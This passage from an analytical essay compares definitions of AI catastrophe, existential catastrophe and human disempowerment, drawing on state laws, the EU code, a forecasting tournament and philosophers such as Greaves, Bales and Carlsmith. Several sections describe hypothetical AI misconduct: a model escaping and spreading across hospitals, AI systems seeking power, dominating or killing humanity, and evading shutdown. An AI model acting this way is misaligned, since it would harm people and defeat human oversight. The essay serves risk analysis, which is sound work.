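| Tournament: extinction | No | No | No |

The cyberattack's cost is well above the states' $1 billion threshold, but the attack may still not count. If a criminal gang directed the model throughout, there was meaningful human oversight, so the attack probably falls outside the states' list of conduct. Europe's code would cover it either way, because its definition of cyber risk includes making attacks easier for criminals. The states' laws also count only damage to property. If $1.2 billion of the cost was lost sales and overtime pay, a court might find that the remaining $800 million was below the threshold.

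Numerical thresholds work worst for the loss of self-government, because it has no victims to count and no date on which it happens. Some definitions of existential catastrophe include it, and Bostrom and Ćirković's loose description might too, but they set their bounds in deaths and money. Europe's code comes closest to covering it, because the code mentions democratic processes, the concentration of power and harms that are hard to reverse. But a company would still have to recognise the loss as a risk from its own model, which is difficult if thousands of separate decisions cause it.

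### One incident or four hundred

The hospital deaths would be a catastrophe by almost anyone's standards. The states' definition excludes them only because no single incident kills more than 50 people. The developer would still have to report each hospital's accident, since people died after a loss of control, but its published plan for catastrophic risk would not have to cover accidents of this kind.

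The answer becomes unclear if all 400 accidents have a common origin, for example if one copy of the model escapes and then spreads to the other hospitals. This could count as one escape with 4,000 victims, far above the threshold, or as 400 local accidents, each below it. Neither law has a rule for choosing between these descriptions.

Insurers have gone to court over the same question. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center, who was insured for about $3.5 billion per "occurrence", argued that the two plane crashes were two occurrences. One jury found a single occurrence for most of the insurers in the first trial, who were bound by a form that defined the word. Another jury found two occurrences for a group of insurers whose policies did not define it.

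Legislators have a good reason to include some clause of this kind. A chatbot with a billion users that contributes to one death a year for every ten million of them contributes to 100 deaths a year. A law that simply added these up might classify almost any popular product as a catastrophic risk, and the term would no longer pick out the dangers legislators had in mind. But the list of conduct already excludes most everyday harms, so a rule that added up the deaths from one model within a year, counting only listed conduct, would cover the hospitals without covering every popular chatbot.

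The tournament's five-year window can also exclude slow disasters. If AI killed 1.9% of the people alive each year, about 9% would die in any five-year period, just short of the threshold. After twenty years, nearly a third of the original population would be dead, but forecasts of no catastrophe would still count as correct.

### Choosing a number for the job

A legal duty needs a trigger that a company and a regulator can both check. California's threshold works reasonably well for reports after an accident, when there are victims to count, but it is less useful for deciding what to do beforehand, when there are none. Europe's code gets its exactness from naming four risks. A regulator can check whether a company assessed them, even if it can't say how large a "significant impact" is.

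The name of a legal category matters too. California forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could truthfully announce "our model poses no catastrophic risk", in the statutory sense, even if the model might lead to the hospital deaths or the loss of self-government. Most readers would probably take the announcement to rule out at least the hospital deaths. A plainer label such as "large single-incident risk" would be less likely to mislead them.

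The tournament counts humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people are alive. This departs from ordinary usage: by the same threshold, wild tigers were extinct in 2010, when conservationists estimated that about 3,200 were left. But the threshold lets people later agree on whether extinction happened without searching for every last survivor, and hardly any plausible future would leave some people alive but fewer than 5,000.

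Whether AI *caused* the deaths is harder to resolve. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a virus, the result could be an AI catastrophe, a biological one or both. California's definition avoids the choice by requiring only that the model contributed materially, which suits a law about a developer's duties. A forecaster who wants to compare AI with pandemics needs a rule for cases that count as both.

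The tournament's events also take too long to score. For dates after 2030, the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because waiting as late as 2100 to award prizes was impractical. A lower threshold would give forecasters more past events to learn from. Samotsvety could start from four pandemics in the past hundred years, which imply about a one-in-three chance per decade, but there is no such record for events that kill a tenth of humanity.

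For AI, forecasters could ask about several thresholds at once, perhaps 50 deaths, a million deaths, the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and extinction. They could score forecasts for the lowest threshold within a few years. The gaps between a person's answers would also show whether they expect AI disasters to come in all sizes, as pandemics do, or think that a very large one would probably kill everyone.

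## What makes a catastrophe existential?

Researchers call a catastrophe "existential" if humanity could never recover from it. Extinction qualifies, but a disaster that killed half of humanity might not, because it would leave about as many people as were alive in the mid-1970s, and their descendants might recover completely. Some futures in which people survive also count, such as a permanent world dictatorship, so a definition can't rely on the death toll alone.

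Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) examines about ten definitions, mostly by looking for a case that each one gets wrong and then repairing the definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) used much the same method. In *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, Anders Sandberg called this "Chisholming", after the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who kept revising his definitions to meet new counterexamples. Greaves's work is closer to explication than to the conceptual analysis it resembles. She wants a useful concept rather than a report of what the words already mean, and she will tolerate a definition that classifies a case oddly if that wouldn't lead anyone to a bad decision.

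An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, so only "existential catastrophe" needs a definition. People often confuse the two terms. Michael Aird's *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a paper in which a pandemic has "a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential risk". A reader can't tell whether one such pandemic in ten thousand would destroy humanity or only endanger it.

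### Extinction

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, but this includes extinctions that wouldn't be catastrophes. Our species will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. If people lasted as long as physics allows, their extinction would not be something anyone should have prevented. Nor would it be a disaster if our descendants slowly evolved into another species and lived well. Greaves therefore tries "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", where sentient beings are those that can feel. "Earth-originating" includes descendants who have moved to other planets but excludes unrelated aliens, so their survival wouldn't make up for the loss of all intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth.

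This version handles the evolved descendants but creates a new difficulty. Suppose AI systems kill every human and then run a thriving civilisation of their own. If they are intelligent and can feel, then intelligent, sentient life from Earth has survived, and no existential catastrophe has occurred. Many people who warn about AI would surely call this a clear example of one, though Greaves accepts that such a takeover need not be a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint. If the machines feel nothing, the same killings do count as an existential catastrophe. The verdict would then depend on whether the machines are conscious, and there is no agreed test for that.

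A similar problem arises if another intelligent species evolves on Earth long after humans go extinct. Aird, in *are existential risks just about humanity*, prefers the phrase "humanity or its descendants" because it excludes a species that isn't descended from humans.

A more serious objection is that extinction is too narrow a criterion. Greaves mentions a nuclear war whose survivors never get beyond subsistence, a permanent totalitarian regime, and a change in climate that greatly reduces how many people the Earth can support but doesn't bring extinction any closer. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a regime that rules the world for thousands of years, with no chance of rebellion, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone starves. If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe is the eruption, even though most of the loss occurred earlier, when the regime became impossible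 to remove.

They still recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever extinction is all that one means, because everybody understands it.

### Loss of value

To include the other cases, Greaves uses extinction as a benchmark and counts any event that is about as bad or worse. This works only if early extinction is enormously bad, which some people deny. That claim follows fairly naturally if the value of a future is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives. It is less clear if people who never exist lose nothing, or if preventing suffering matters far more than adding happiness. Others think animals would be better off without us. People with these views would need a different benchmark, though they may well agree that a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe.

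The most direct version counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction therefore compares one loss with another, which makes sense even on a scale with an arbitrary zero. In Celsius, for example, a fall of ten degrees is twice a fall of five.

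Suppose someone helps a stranger across a road. The delay affects whom the stranger meets, and so which children are born. A century later, one of their descendants founds a tyranny that never ends. Helping the stranger caused an enormous loss of value, so on this definition it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange", but harmless. Nobody could have predicted the result, and refusing to help might just as easily have led to a tyranny.

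Counting only *foreseeable* harm is a better way to exclude the road-crossing than counting only the harm within the event itself, and it leads to a definition in terms of expected value. The second rule would exclude the road-crossing, since nothing bad happens during the walk, and would still count the Boxing Day tsunami of 2004, which was a catastrophe partly because the deaths were part of it. But it would also exclude the clearest examples, extinction and permanent tyranny, because nearly all the loss from them lies in the centuries afterwards.

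### Expected value

The expected value of the future is the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. For an event C, Greaves's condition is

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)].

- **E(V)** is the expected value of the future on the evidence that someone has now.
- **E_C(V)** is the expected value on the supposition that C happens.
- **E_X(V)** is the expected value on the supposition that humanity immediately and painlessly dies out.
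- **α**, the Greek letter alpha, is whatever we choose as "a large fraction".

C is an existential catastrophe if it would destroy more than a fraction α of the value that extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests 90% for α but considers 50% reasonable too. She accepts that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the ordinary concept is also vague about how large the loss must be.

The condition uses an estimate made on the supposition that the event happens, because tracking changes in someone's actual estimate over time would give the wrong answers. Extinction would not lower anyone's estimate, since nobody would be left to make one. A bad day might lower a person's estimate sharply without being an existential catastrophe.

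Greaves separates two ways to work out E_C(V) with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to win, but the regime has AI technology that makes its rule permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. The question is whether the public finding out would be an existential catastrophe.

Suppose the future is worth 100 if the resistance can win and 5 if it can't, and that, on the public's evidence, there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. The expected value of the future is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 90.5.

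**Conditioning** means treating C as news and revising every probability to fit it. If the public discovered strong evidence of the lock-in, the probability that the regime is permanent might rise to 99%. The expected value would fall to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, a loss of about 93%. The discovery would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, even though it only revealed a loss that had already happened.

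**Counterfactual imaging** means asking what would follow if C happened, while keeping fixed whatever C could not affect. A discovery can't change whether a regime is permanent, and if the regime is in fact weak, the evidence would be misleading. The probability of lock-in therefore stays at 10% and the expected value at 90.5, so the discovery is not a catastrophe. If the news made the resistance give up a fight it could have won, that loss would count under imaging, because the news would have caused it.

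The same distinction matters in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about acts that are evidence of a good outcome without causing it. Greaves prefers imaging, although she doubts that conditioning would lead to bad decisions here. She argues that an investigation that might bring terrible news might also bring good news, so avoiding it gains nothing. That seems right for honest investigations, but a censor could suppress only the bad news. If we used conditioning, the censor would count as reducing existential risk, which is a good reason to accept the more complicated definition using imaging.

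Probabilities based on evidence cause trouble with past events. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent tyranny took over that year, their probabilities already include it, and supposing that it happened doesn't change expected value. Greaves replies that one can judge the takeover by the evidence available before it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the problem by using objective probabilities, which can change without anyone knowing. But if the laws of physics fix the whole future, the objective probability of what actually happens is always 1, and no event lowers expected value. One would have to use less fundamental chances, such as the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy estimated at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves thinks this could work, but one would have to decide which sciences to take the chances from, and she finds it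 simpler to use evidence.

### Lost potential

Most writers on the subject define existential catastrophe by lost potential. Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* described an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He compared this to a person's life, where severe brain damage or a life sentence, like death, can take away most of what the person hoped to do. His later and better-known definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

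These are simpler than Greaves's inequality, but they depend on what "potential" means. Ord deliberately leaves open how the possible futures determine potential, and Greaves considers three readings.

Potential might be the value of the best future that is still possible. To test this reading, she describes a dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch. The regime will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. Suppose the expected value of the future was 100 before the takeover and would be 0 after extinction. A lasting regime is worth 5, and a successful revolt would restore the full 100. The expected value after the takeover is

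0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95.

The loss is 94.05, which exceeds even a 90% threshold. But if humanity's potential is the value of its best possible future, humanity has lost none, because that future is still worth 100. Extinction might not reduce this potential either, since physics arguably leaves a tiny chance that particles will randomly reassemble into people.

With the same numbers, we can vary the chance of escape.

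| Chance of escape | Expected value after the takeover | Loss | Existential if α is 90%? | Existential if α is 50%? | Best possible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 95 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| 1% | 5.95 | 94.05 | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| 5% | 9.75 | 90.25 | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| 10% | 14.5 | 85.5 | No | Yes | 100 |
| 40% | 43 | 57 | No | Yes | 100 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 47.5 | No | No | 100 |

The best possible future changes only when the last chance of recovery disappears, which is too late to help anyone who wants to prevent such a regime. But the table also shows that the choice of α matters, since a takeover with a 40% chance of recovery is existential at one of the thresholds Greaves finds reasonable and not at the other. A developer who promises that its technology will cause no existential catastrophe therefore promises much more if α is 50% than if α is higher.

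Defining potential as how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible also fails. A tyranny can last because people act badly, so assuming they will act well leaves out that danger.

The remaining reading treats potential as expected value. Greaves concludes that definitions based on potential, properly understood, are equivalent to definitions based on expected value, and that referring to expected value directly is less confusing.

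However, the equivalence makes the definition less similar to the concept it is meant to explicate. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, points out that humanity could avoid catastrophe and still fall far short of what is possible. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1,000 but the expected value is only 100, because most futures are mediocre. An event that fixes the future at exactly 100 rules out the best 90% of what humanity might have achieved, and many people would call that a destruction of potential. Greaves would not count it, because the expected value does not change. For deciding what to prevent, she is probably right, since the event also rules out everything worse than 100. But someone who cares about "potential" because of what humanity could become will think that she has left out part of the concept.

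### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord turned to expected value to handle cases like a dictatorship that leaves only a slight chance of escape. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, so if humanity did escape, the takeover would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe, even though people had good reason to fear it as one. On the expected-value definition, the takeover was an existential catastrophe and the escape was a great gain. They call such a gain an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and use "existential hope" for the chance of one. In the example above, a successful revolt raises the expected value from 5.95 to 100. They suggest that the origin of life may also have been a eucatastrophe.

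They also hold that losing the last hope of escape would be a *second* existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of what remained, but in the example this loss lowers the expected value only from 5.95 to 5, or by 16%. The loss exceeds 50% only if life under the regime is worth less than about 1. Even then, the second catastrophe removes roughly one unit of value and the first about 99. Two events can both be existential catastrophes although one is a hundred times as bad as the other, so the label alone isn't enough to decide how much to spend on preventing them.

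The same action can reduce existential risk and increase existential hope. Suppose the future is worth 100 if governments agree on some safeguard and 10 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The expected value is 55, so agreement would add 45 and failure would take away 45. If losing half of the expected value counts as an existential catastrophe and gaining half counts as a eucatastrophe, a diplomat who makes agreement more likely is reducing the risk of one and increasing the hope of the other. If agreement were already 99% likely, the expected value would be 99.1. Failure would still take away 89.1, but agreement would add only 0.9, which is too little to count as a eucatastrophe.

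### Replacing "bad" with something countable

All of these definitions refer to value except those that mention only extinction. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both saw advantages in a purely descriptive definition, with no evaluative words. Scientists who avoid value judgements in their work might find it easier to use, and disagreements about what is good would affect it differently.

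Two people can agree about every fact and still differ widely on the risk of existential catastrophe. Suppose both think there is a 10% chance that humanity dies out soon, a 40% chance that it gives up space travel for good and lives happily on Earth until the Sun destroys it, and a 50% chance that it settles the galaxy. If one of them measures value by the total amount of happiness, they may think that staying on Earth loses nearly all of it, and so put the risk at 50%. If the other is content with a long and happy life on Earth, they will put it at 10%.

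Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that a happy civilisation on Earth could count as an existential catastrophe without anyone alive recognising it as one. Arepo would separate questions about how long people survive from questions about how well they live. *Democratising Risk* argues more broadly that abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral assumptions that most people don't share.

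A definition based on something countable would remove this source of disagreement. For example, it might count any event that keeps the population below a million for the next thousand years. Both forecasters would then have to answer 10%. But this definition leaves out a tyranny over ten billion people, which nearly everyone who uses the term considers a clear case. One could add standards for elections, prisons or average income, but a clever enough tyrant could meet each of them.

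The countable definition also removes the reason for concern. On Greaves's definition, "An existential catastrophe would be terrible" is nearly true by definition, because the definition compares the event with extinction and assumes that extinction is terrible. On the countable definition, the same sentence is a substantive moral claim. A person who thinks that animals would be better off without us could accept a forecast of existential catastrophe and deny that anyone should act on it. Anyone who argues from "this could cause an existential catastrophe" to "we must prevent it" would therefore also need to defend the premise that the catastrophe would be terrible. That may be a good thing, as long as people notice that the premise is missing.

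Greaves sees no clear advantage in either a purely descriptive definition or one that depends on value judgements. Under a descriptive definition, people with different values will agree about which events count as existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad those events are. If the definition depends on value judgements, they will disagree about which events count, though they will agree about how bad existential catastrophes are.

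Greaves's preferred definition adds to the inequality the condition that the loss of expected value must be permanent. Without this condition, the definition could include a case in which a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people this century, all in constant torment, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as great as from extinction. Greaves would rather leave this case out, because the realistic dangers all reduce well-being for the whole of the future.

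Adding such conditions makes a definition more informative about the cases that matter, but also more complicated and less widely applicable. As with the sixteen futures, the stricter definition gives warnings more content and reassurances less. If "permanent" meant that the loss in fact lasts for ever, the narrow escape hatch would cause the same problem as before. One therefore has to judge permanence from the time of the event, by asking whether the expected value of every later period is much lower than it would have been without the event.

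### Lists and families

In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), Émile Torres criticised Bostrom's 2002 account, which defines an existential risk as one that affects all later generations and leaves them dead or crippled beyond recovery. Torres later compared five definitions and tentatively concluded that the best one depends on the audience. For the public, Torres recommends "human extinction or civilizational collapse", while a significant loss of expected value may be the better definition for establishing the subject as an academic field. This fits Carnap's view that an explicatum serves a purpose, but it means that estimates need to be reported with the definition they use. A newspaper would mislead the public if it reported a researcher's estimate of the chance of losing most expected value as the chance of extinction or collapse.

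Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, avoid value functions and give a list. For them, humanity fails to survive AI if one of three things happens within a few thousand years:

- human life ends completely;
- the population falls drastically for thousands of years;
- AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices.

They leave out a "mere loss of control", in which AI systems govern but people keep much freedom in their private lives, although other writers count permanent loss of human control as existential. The list is much easier to apply to AI than Greaves's inequality. Under the list, it is an existential catastrophe if machines kill everyone and then flourish, as most people would expect, because human life has ended. Uploading people's minds into computers is a borderline case, which the three philosophers are inclined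 to treat as a kind of survival.

Kate Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, replied with a case that the list omits. AI systems might compete with people for resources until everyone alive had a very low level of well-being, even though the population stayed large and people still made their own choices. She thinks this could be as bad as extinction. Cappelen and colleagues concede that their definition excludes this case, and they call the choice a matter of conceptual engineering, in which different definitions suit different purposes. They doubt that including it would change their estimates much, because they question whether AI systems driven by competition to push people down to subsistence would stop there.

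Cappelen and colleagues' estimates are quite sensitive to a change of this kind. They calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that four safeguards fail: technical limits on AI, a ban, alignment of the systems' goals with ours, and human oversight. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the result is 6.25%. Suppose a wider definition raised the chance of failure to 60% for alignment and oversight, because these would now have to protect people's well-being as well as their lives. The result would then be 9%, which is 44% higher, without any new facts about AI.

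Vredenburgh also draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden attack by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones, which weaken society through many smaller disruptions. Accumulative risks are hard to fit into any definition that requires an event. If a hundred separate decisions each reduced the expected value of the future by 3%, less than 5% would be left at the end, but no single decision would come near a threshold of 50% or 90%. Treating all hundred as one long event would require someone to decide where it begins and ends, as a court would have to with the 400 hospital accidents.

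A paper's definition of existential risk can also conflict with its definition of catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines catastrophic risk by widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. It adopts Ord's definition of existential risk and classes existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. But Ord also counts an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress as existential, if our potential is much greater than what we have now. Such a decision might cause no deaths or disruption, which would make it existential but not catastrophic.

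*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) proposed treating existential catastrophe as a family of outcomes instead of a single scale of damage. It describes each future by whether humanity survives biologically, how much of civilisation's capacity remains, and how much meaningful agency people have. Extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment then get separate probabilities. This is more complicated than a single number, and it doesn't settle how bad a loss of agency is compared with a collapse, but people who disagree about that value judgement can still use the same forecasts.

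## What have people lost when they are disempowered?

A patient who lets her doctor choose her medicine gives up some control over her treatment, but hardly anyone would say the doctor has disempowered her. If AI systems seized every government and army and nobody could ever remove them, nearly everyone would say they had disempowered humanity. Between these cases, people use "disempowered" for losses as different as a job, a vote and trust in one's own judgement.

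### Whose power, and over what

The doctor in this example controls the patient's access to the medicine and much of what she understands about her health. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, say that this creates a *potential* for disempowerment. On their account, whether she actually loses power depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interest. That seems right but incomplete, because it also matters whether she can leave. A patient who can dismiss her doctor is better placed than one who can't, even if the two doctors behave identically.

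Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows a similar case from the philosopher Amy Allen. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their good, so the coach has power over the players without disempowering them.

A claim about disempowerment also leaves open who loses power. If a dictator used obedient AI systems to rule everyone else, most people would be disempowered, but humanity in one sense would not be, because a human would still decide where civilisation went.

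People can lose power without anyone else gaining it. Bales mentions the possibility that the spread of AI systems makes the world too complex for people to understand or shape. People would then have less power even if no AI system sought power.

The loss may be sudden or slow. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts older scenarios, in which AI systems rapidly seize control, with newer ones, in which people's influence shrinks while the technology steadily improves. A slow loss might be easier to reverse at first, but there is no obvious point at which to raise the alarm.

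### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales, a philosopher, sorts these losses with the help of an older distinction. One person has *power over* another to the extent that they can get the other to do things that the other would not otherwise do. *Power to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things. Bales then defines three kinds of disempowerment:

- **Domination** is being under someone's illegitimate power.
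- **Incapacitation** is losing the capacity to build a good daily life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing.
- **Disenfranchisement** is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

These losses can occur separately. An AI system that hired people at good wages would direct their work without ruining their lives. Machines might steer civilisation while leaving people comfortable and free in their private lives. The dictator with obedient machines dominates everyone but does not disenfranchise humanity, because Bales counts even one person's whims as human influence.

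The distinction shows that a simple argument that people will lose power uses "power" in two senses. Its premises are that AI systems will gain power and that whenever one party gains power, another loses it. The second premise is true of domination, since nobody can dominate without someone to dominate, but false of "power to". For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients gain as well. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that "power to" helps with almost any goal.

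The argument can be repaired by showing *how* the machines' gain would hurt people. They might take land and energy that people need, or use their new abilities to dominate people. Bales finds that the case for domination needs a fine balance, with systems strong enough to control people but not so strong that human labour is useless to them and human resistance harmless.

Bales distinguishes extinction from disempowerment, although extinction also ends human influence. Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, counts extinction as an example of disempowerment. On Dung's usage, "AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100" is true whether everyone dies or people survive without power, so the claim rules out fewer outcomes. If the word applies only to survivors, the same claim is false if everyone dies, even though that outcome is worse than the one predicted.

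### Left out by AI, or no longer needed

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a six-step argument whose conclusion is an existential catastrophe by 2070. In the fifth step, AI systems seek power in unintended ways, to the point of "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity", where "~" means "roughly". A footnote defines power as, roughly, whatever helps many different agents pursue many different aims. Carlsmith doesn't define disempowerment separately, but a comparison with chimpanzees shows what he means. Chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no single person or institution rules it. Many competing AI systems could likewise disempower humanity without any of them ruling alone.

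His wording excludes temporary losses and a dictator with obedient machines. It also excludes a future in which people have knowingly chosen to share power with AI systems. This condition of informed choice resembles the coach's consent, but it is harder to apply to a whole species. If parliaments hand over one decision after another, each time on the advice of the systems that will receive it, it isn't clear whether humanity has chosen this.

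Carlsmith gives the fifth step a 40% chance if the earlier ones hold, and gives the sixth, that the disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, a 95% chance. Both figures depend on how severe a loss "disempowerment" implies. Suppose someone thinks a mild form has a 40% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 50% chance of being an existential catastrophe. For a severe form, the same person's figures are 10% and 95%. Multiplying the two steps gives 20% for the mild form and 9.5% for the severe one. But if the person has the mild form in mind at the fifth step and the severe one at the sixth, the result is 38%, which is far too high for either form. This is a real risk, since Bales argues that many cases of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe, as Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

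*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power even if AI systems don't seek it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. States that live on oil revenue show what can happen when a government needs its citizens less. If AI systems replaced people in most of these roles, voting and shopping would give people less influence than they do now, and there would be less pressure to keep people healthy, educated and content. Humanity would then be disempowered, which the paper explains as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

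They distinguish a relative form of disempowerment from an absolute one.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People stay wealthy but direct a shrinking share of what the economy does | People can't afford necessities in a rich economy |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the edge of a mostly machine-made culture | People can't follow the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
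| State | Elections continue, but AI systems draft and carry out most policy | People live under laws they can't understand, and the state treats them as a nuisance or a threat |

People can be relatively disempowered in an economy while commanding more resources than before. Suppose an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000, and the part that people direct grows from 100 to 200. People can now buy twice as much, but their share has fallen from 100% to 20%. This doesn't fit Kulveit and colleagues' explanation of "disempowered", at least until people's influence over outcomes has gone too. Kulveit and colleagues still regard it as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most of its resources to ends it had chosen. Many people would accept that loss for the sake of the growth, but hardly anyone would accept absolute disempowerment. A forecast of "gradual disempowerment" is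 therefore hard to act on unless it specifies which form it means.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measures such as AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of popular content that people create. These would be fairly exact, but they mostly measure delegation. If AI systems came to read every hospital scan, and read them better than people, the figures would change in the same way as they would in a takeover. An index of this kind needs to be paired with a measure of whether people could take the decisions back and what they would lose by doing so.

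"Loss of control" is often used as if it meant disempowerment. By the wording of the European Union's code of practice, a model that escapes to one forgotten server is out of control, because people can no longer reliably shut it down, but it has disempowered nobody. Conversely, Kulveit and colleagues point out that every AI system might follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from what people want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. This description is closer to disempowerment, but it leaves out a decline that never reaches a crisis.

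### Two outcomes in one question

In their survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and worded the rest of the question in three ways.

| What causes the outcome | Time limit | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 10% |
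| Future AI advances | Within the next 100 years | 5% |

The wording about control received the higher median, 10% rather than 5%, but it should get a probability no higher than the general wording. If people's inability to control AI systems causes the outcome, then AI advances have surely helped cause it, so the wording about control describes a narrower set of futures. Perhaps its median was higher because mentioning a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. This inconsistency is a reason not to read much into the difference between the two medians.

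The mean answer to the first wording was 16.2%, more than three times the median, so a minority of respondents must have given very high figures. We can't tell from the question whether they were more worried about the same outcome or meant something milder by "disempowerment".

Two researchers could both answer 5% but disagree about which outcome is more likely. One might put extinction at 4.5% and disempowerment without extinction at 0.5%, and the other might reverse the figures. The first has reason to worry most about engineered diseases and weapons, and the second about who will control the economy in fifty years. The word "similarly" rules out mild losses of power, but someone who thinks permanent rule by machines would be bearable still has to decide whether it is "similar" to everyone's death.

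Any study that reuses the question has the same ambiguity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University using a version of it. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The study gives several likely reasons why this was higher than the researchers' 5%, including a self-selected audience, a small change in the wording and the two years of AI progress in between. The audience may also have understood disempowerment more broadly, and two separate questions would have shown whether they did.

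### Counting what a person can bring about

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a numerical measure for artificial agents such as robots, which they called "empowerment". It treats the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the input and later states of the world as the output. An agent is empowered to the extent that its actions make a detectable difference to those later states.

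In symbols, the empowerment of an agent in state s is

𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′),

where

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) × p(s′ | s, a) × log₂ [ p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′) ], summed over all actions a and later states s′.

- **A** is the agent's action, or sequence of actions, and **a** is one particular choice.
- **S′** is the state of the world afterwards, and **s′** is one particular state.
- **p(a)** is the probability that the agent chooses a.
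- **p(s′ | s, a)** is the probability that s′ follows if the agent does a in state s.
- **p(s′)** is the overall probability of s′, averaged over the agent's choices.
- **I(A; S′)** is the mutual information between action and result, in bits. It measures how much an observer who saw only the result would learn about the action.
- **max** means that we use whichever p(a) makes this quantity largest. Engineers call that largest value the channel's capacity.

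If the result of every action is certain, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

For example, an eighty-year-old woman who can stay at home, move in with her daughter, or enter one of two care homes has four reachable outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a council puts an AI system in charge of allocating care and the system withdraws two of these options, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If it withdraws a third, she has one option left and her empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

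The measure also falls when choices are unreliable. Suppose the woman has two options left and the system carries out her choice 90% of the time, but otherwise sends her to the other place. Her empowerment is then about 0.53 bits. If the system ignores her form and tosses a coin, her empowerment is 0, however many options the form lists. This is a strength of the measure, because being given a choice that has no effect is a familiar kind of disempowerment.

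But the number falls from 2 bits to 1 whichever two options she loses. They might be the two care homes, which she never wanted, or her own home and her daughter's.

### Averaging over goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed another measure in 2021, which they called POWER and which takes account of what an agent might want. In the form that Thorstad gives,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ].

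- **s** is the state the agent is in now.
- **R** is a reward function, which gives every state a score. It stands for a goal.
- **E** is the average over many possible goals, weighted by how likely each one is. The weights have to come from somewhere, and the answer depends on them.
- **V\*(s, γ)** is the total reward that the agent would collect from s onwards if it acted as well as possible for the goal R.
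- **γ** (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the discount rate. A reward one step later counts γ times as much.
- **R(s)** is the reward for the present state. The formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer change where it is.
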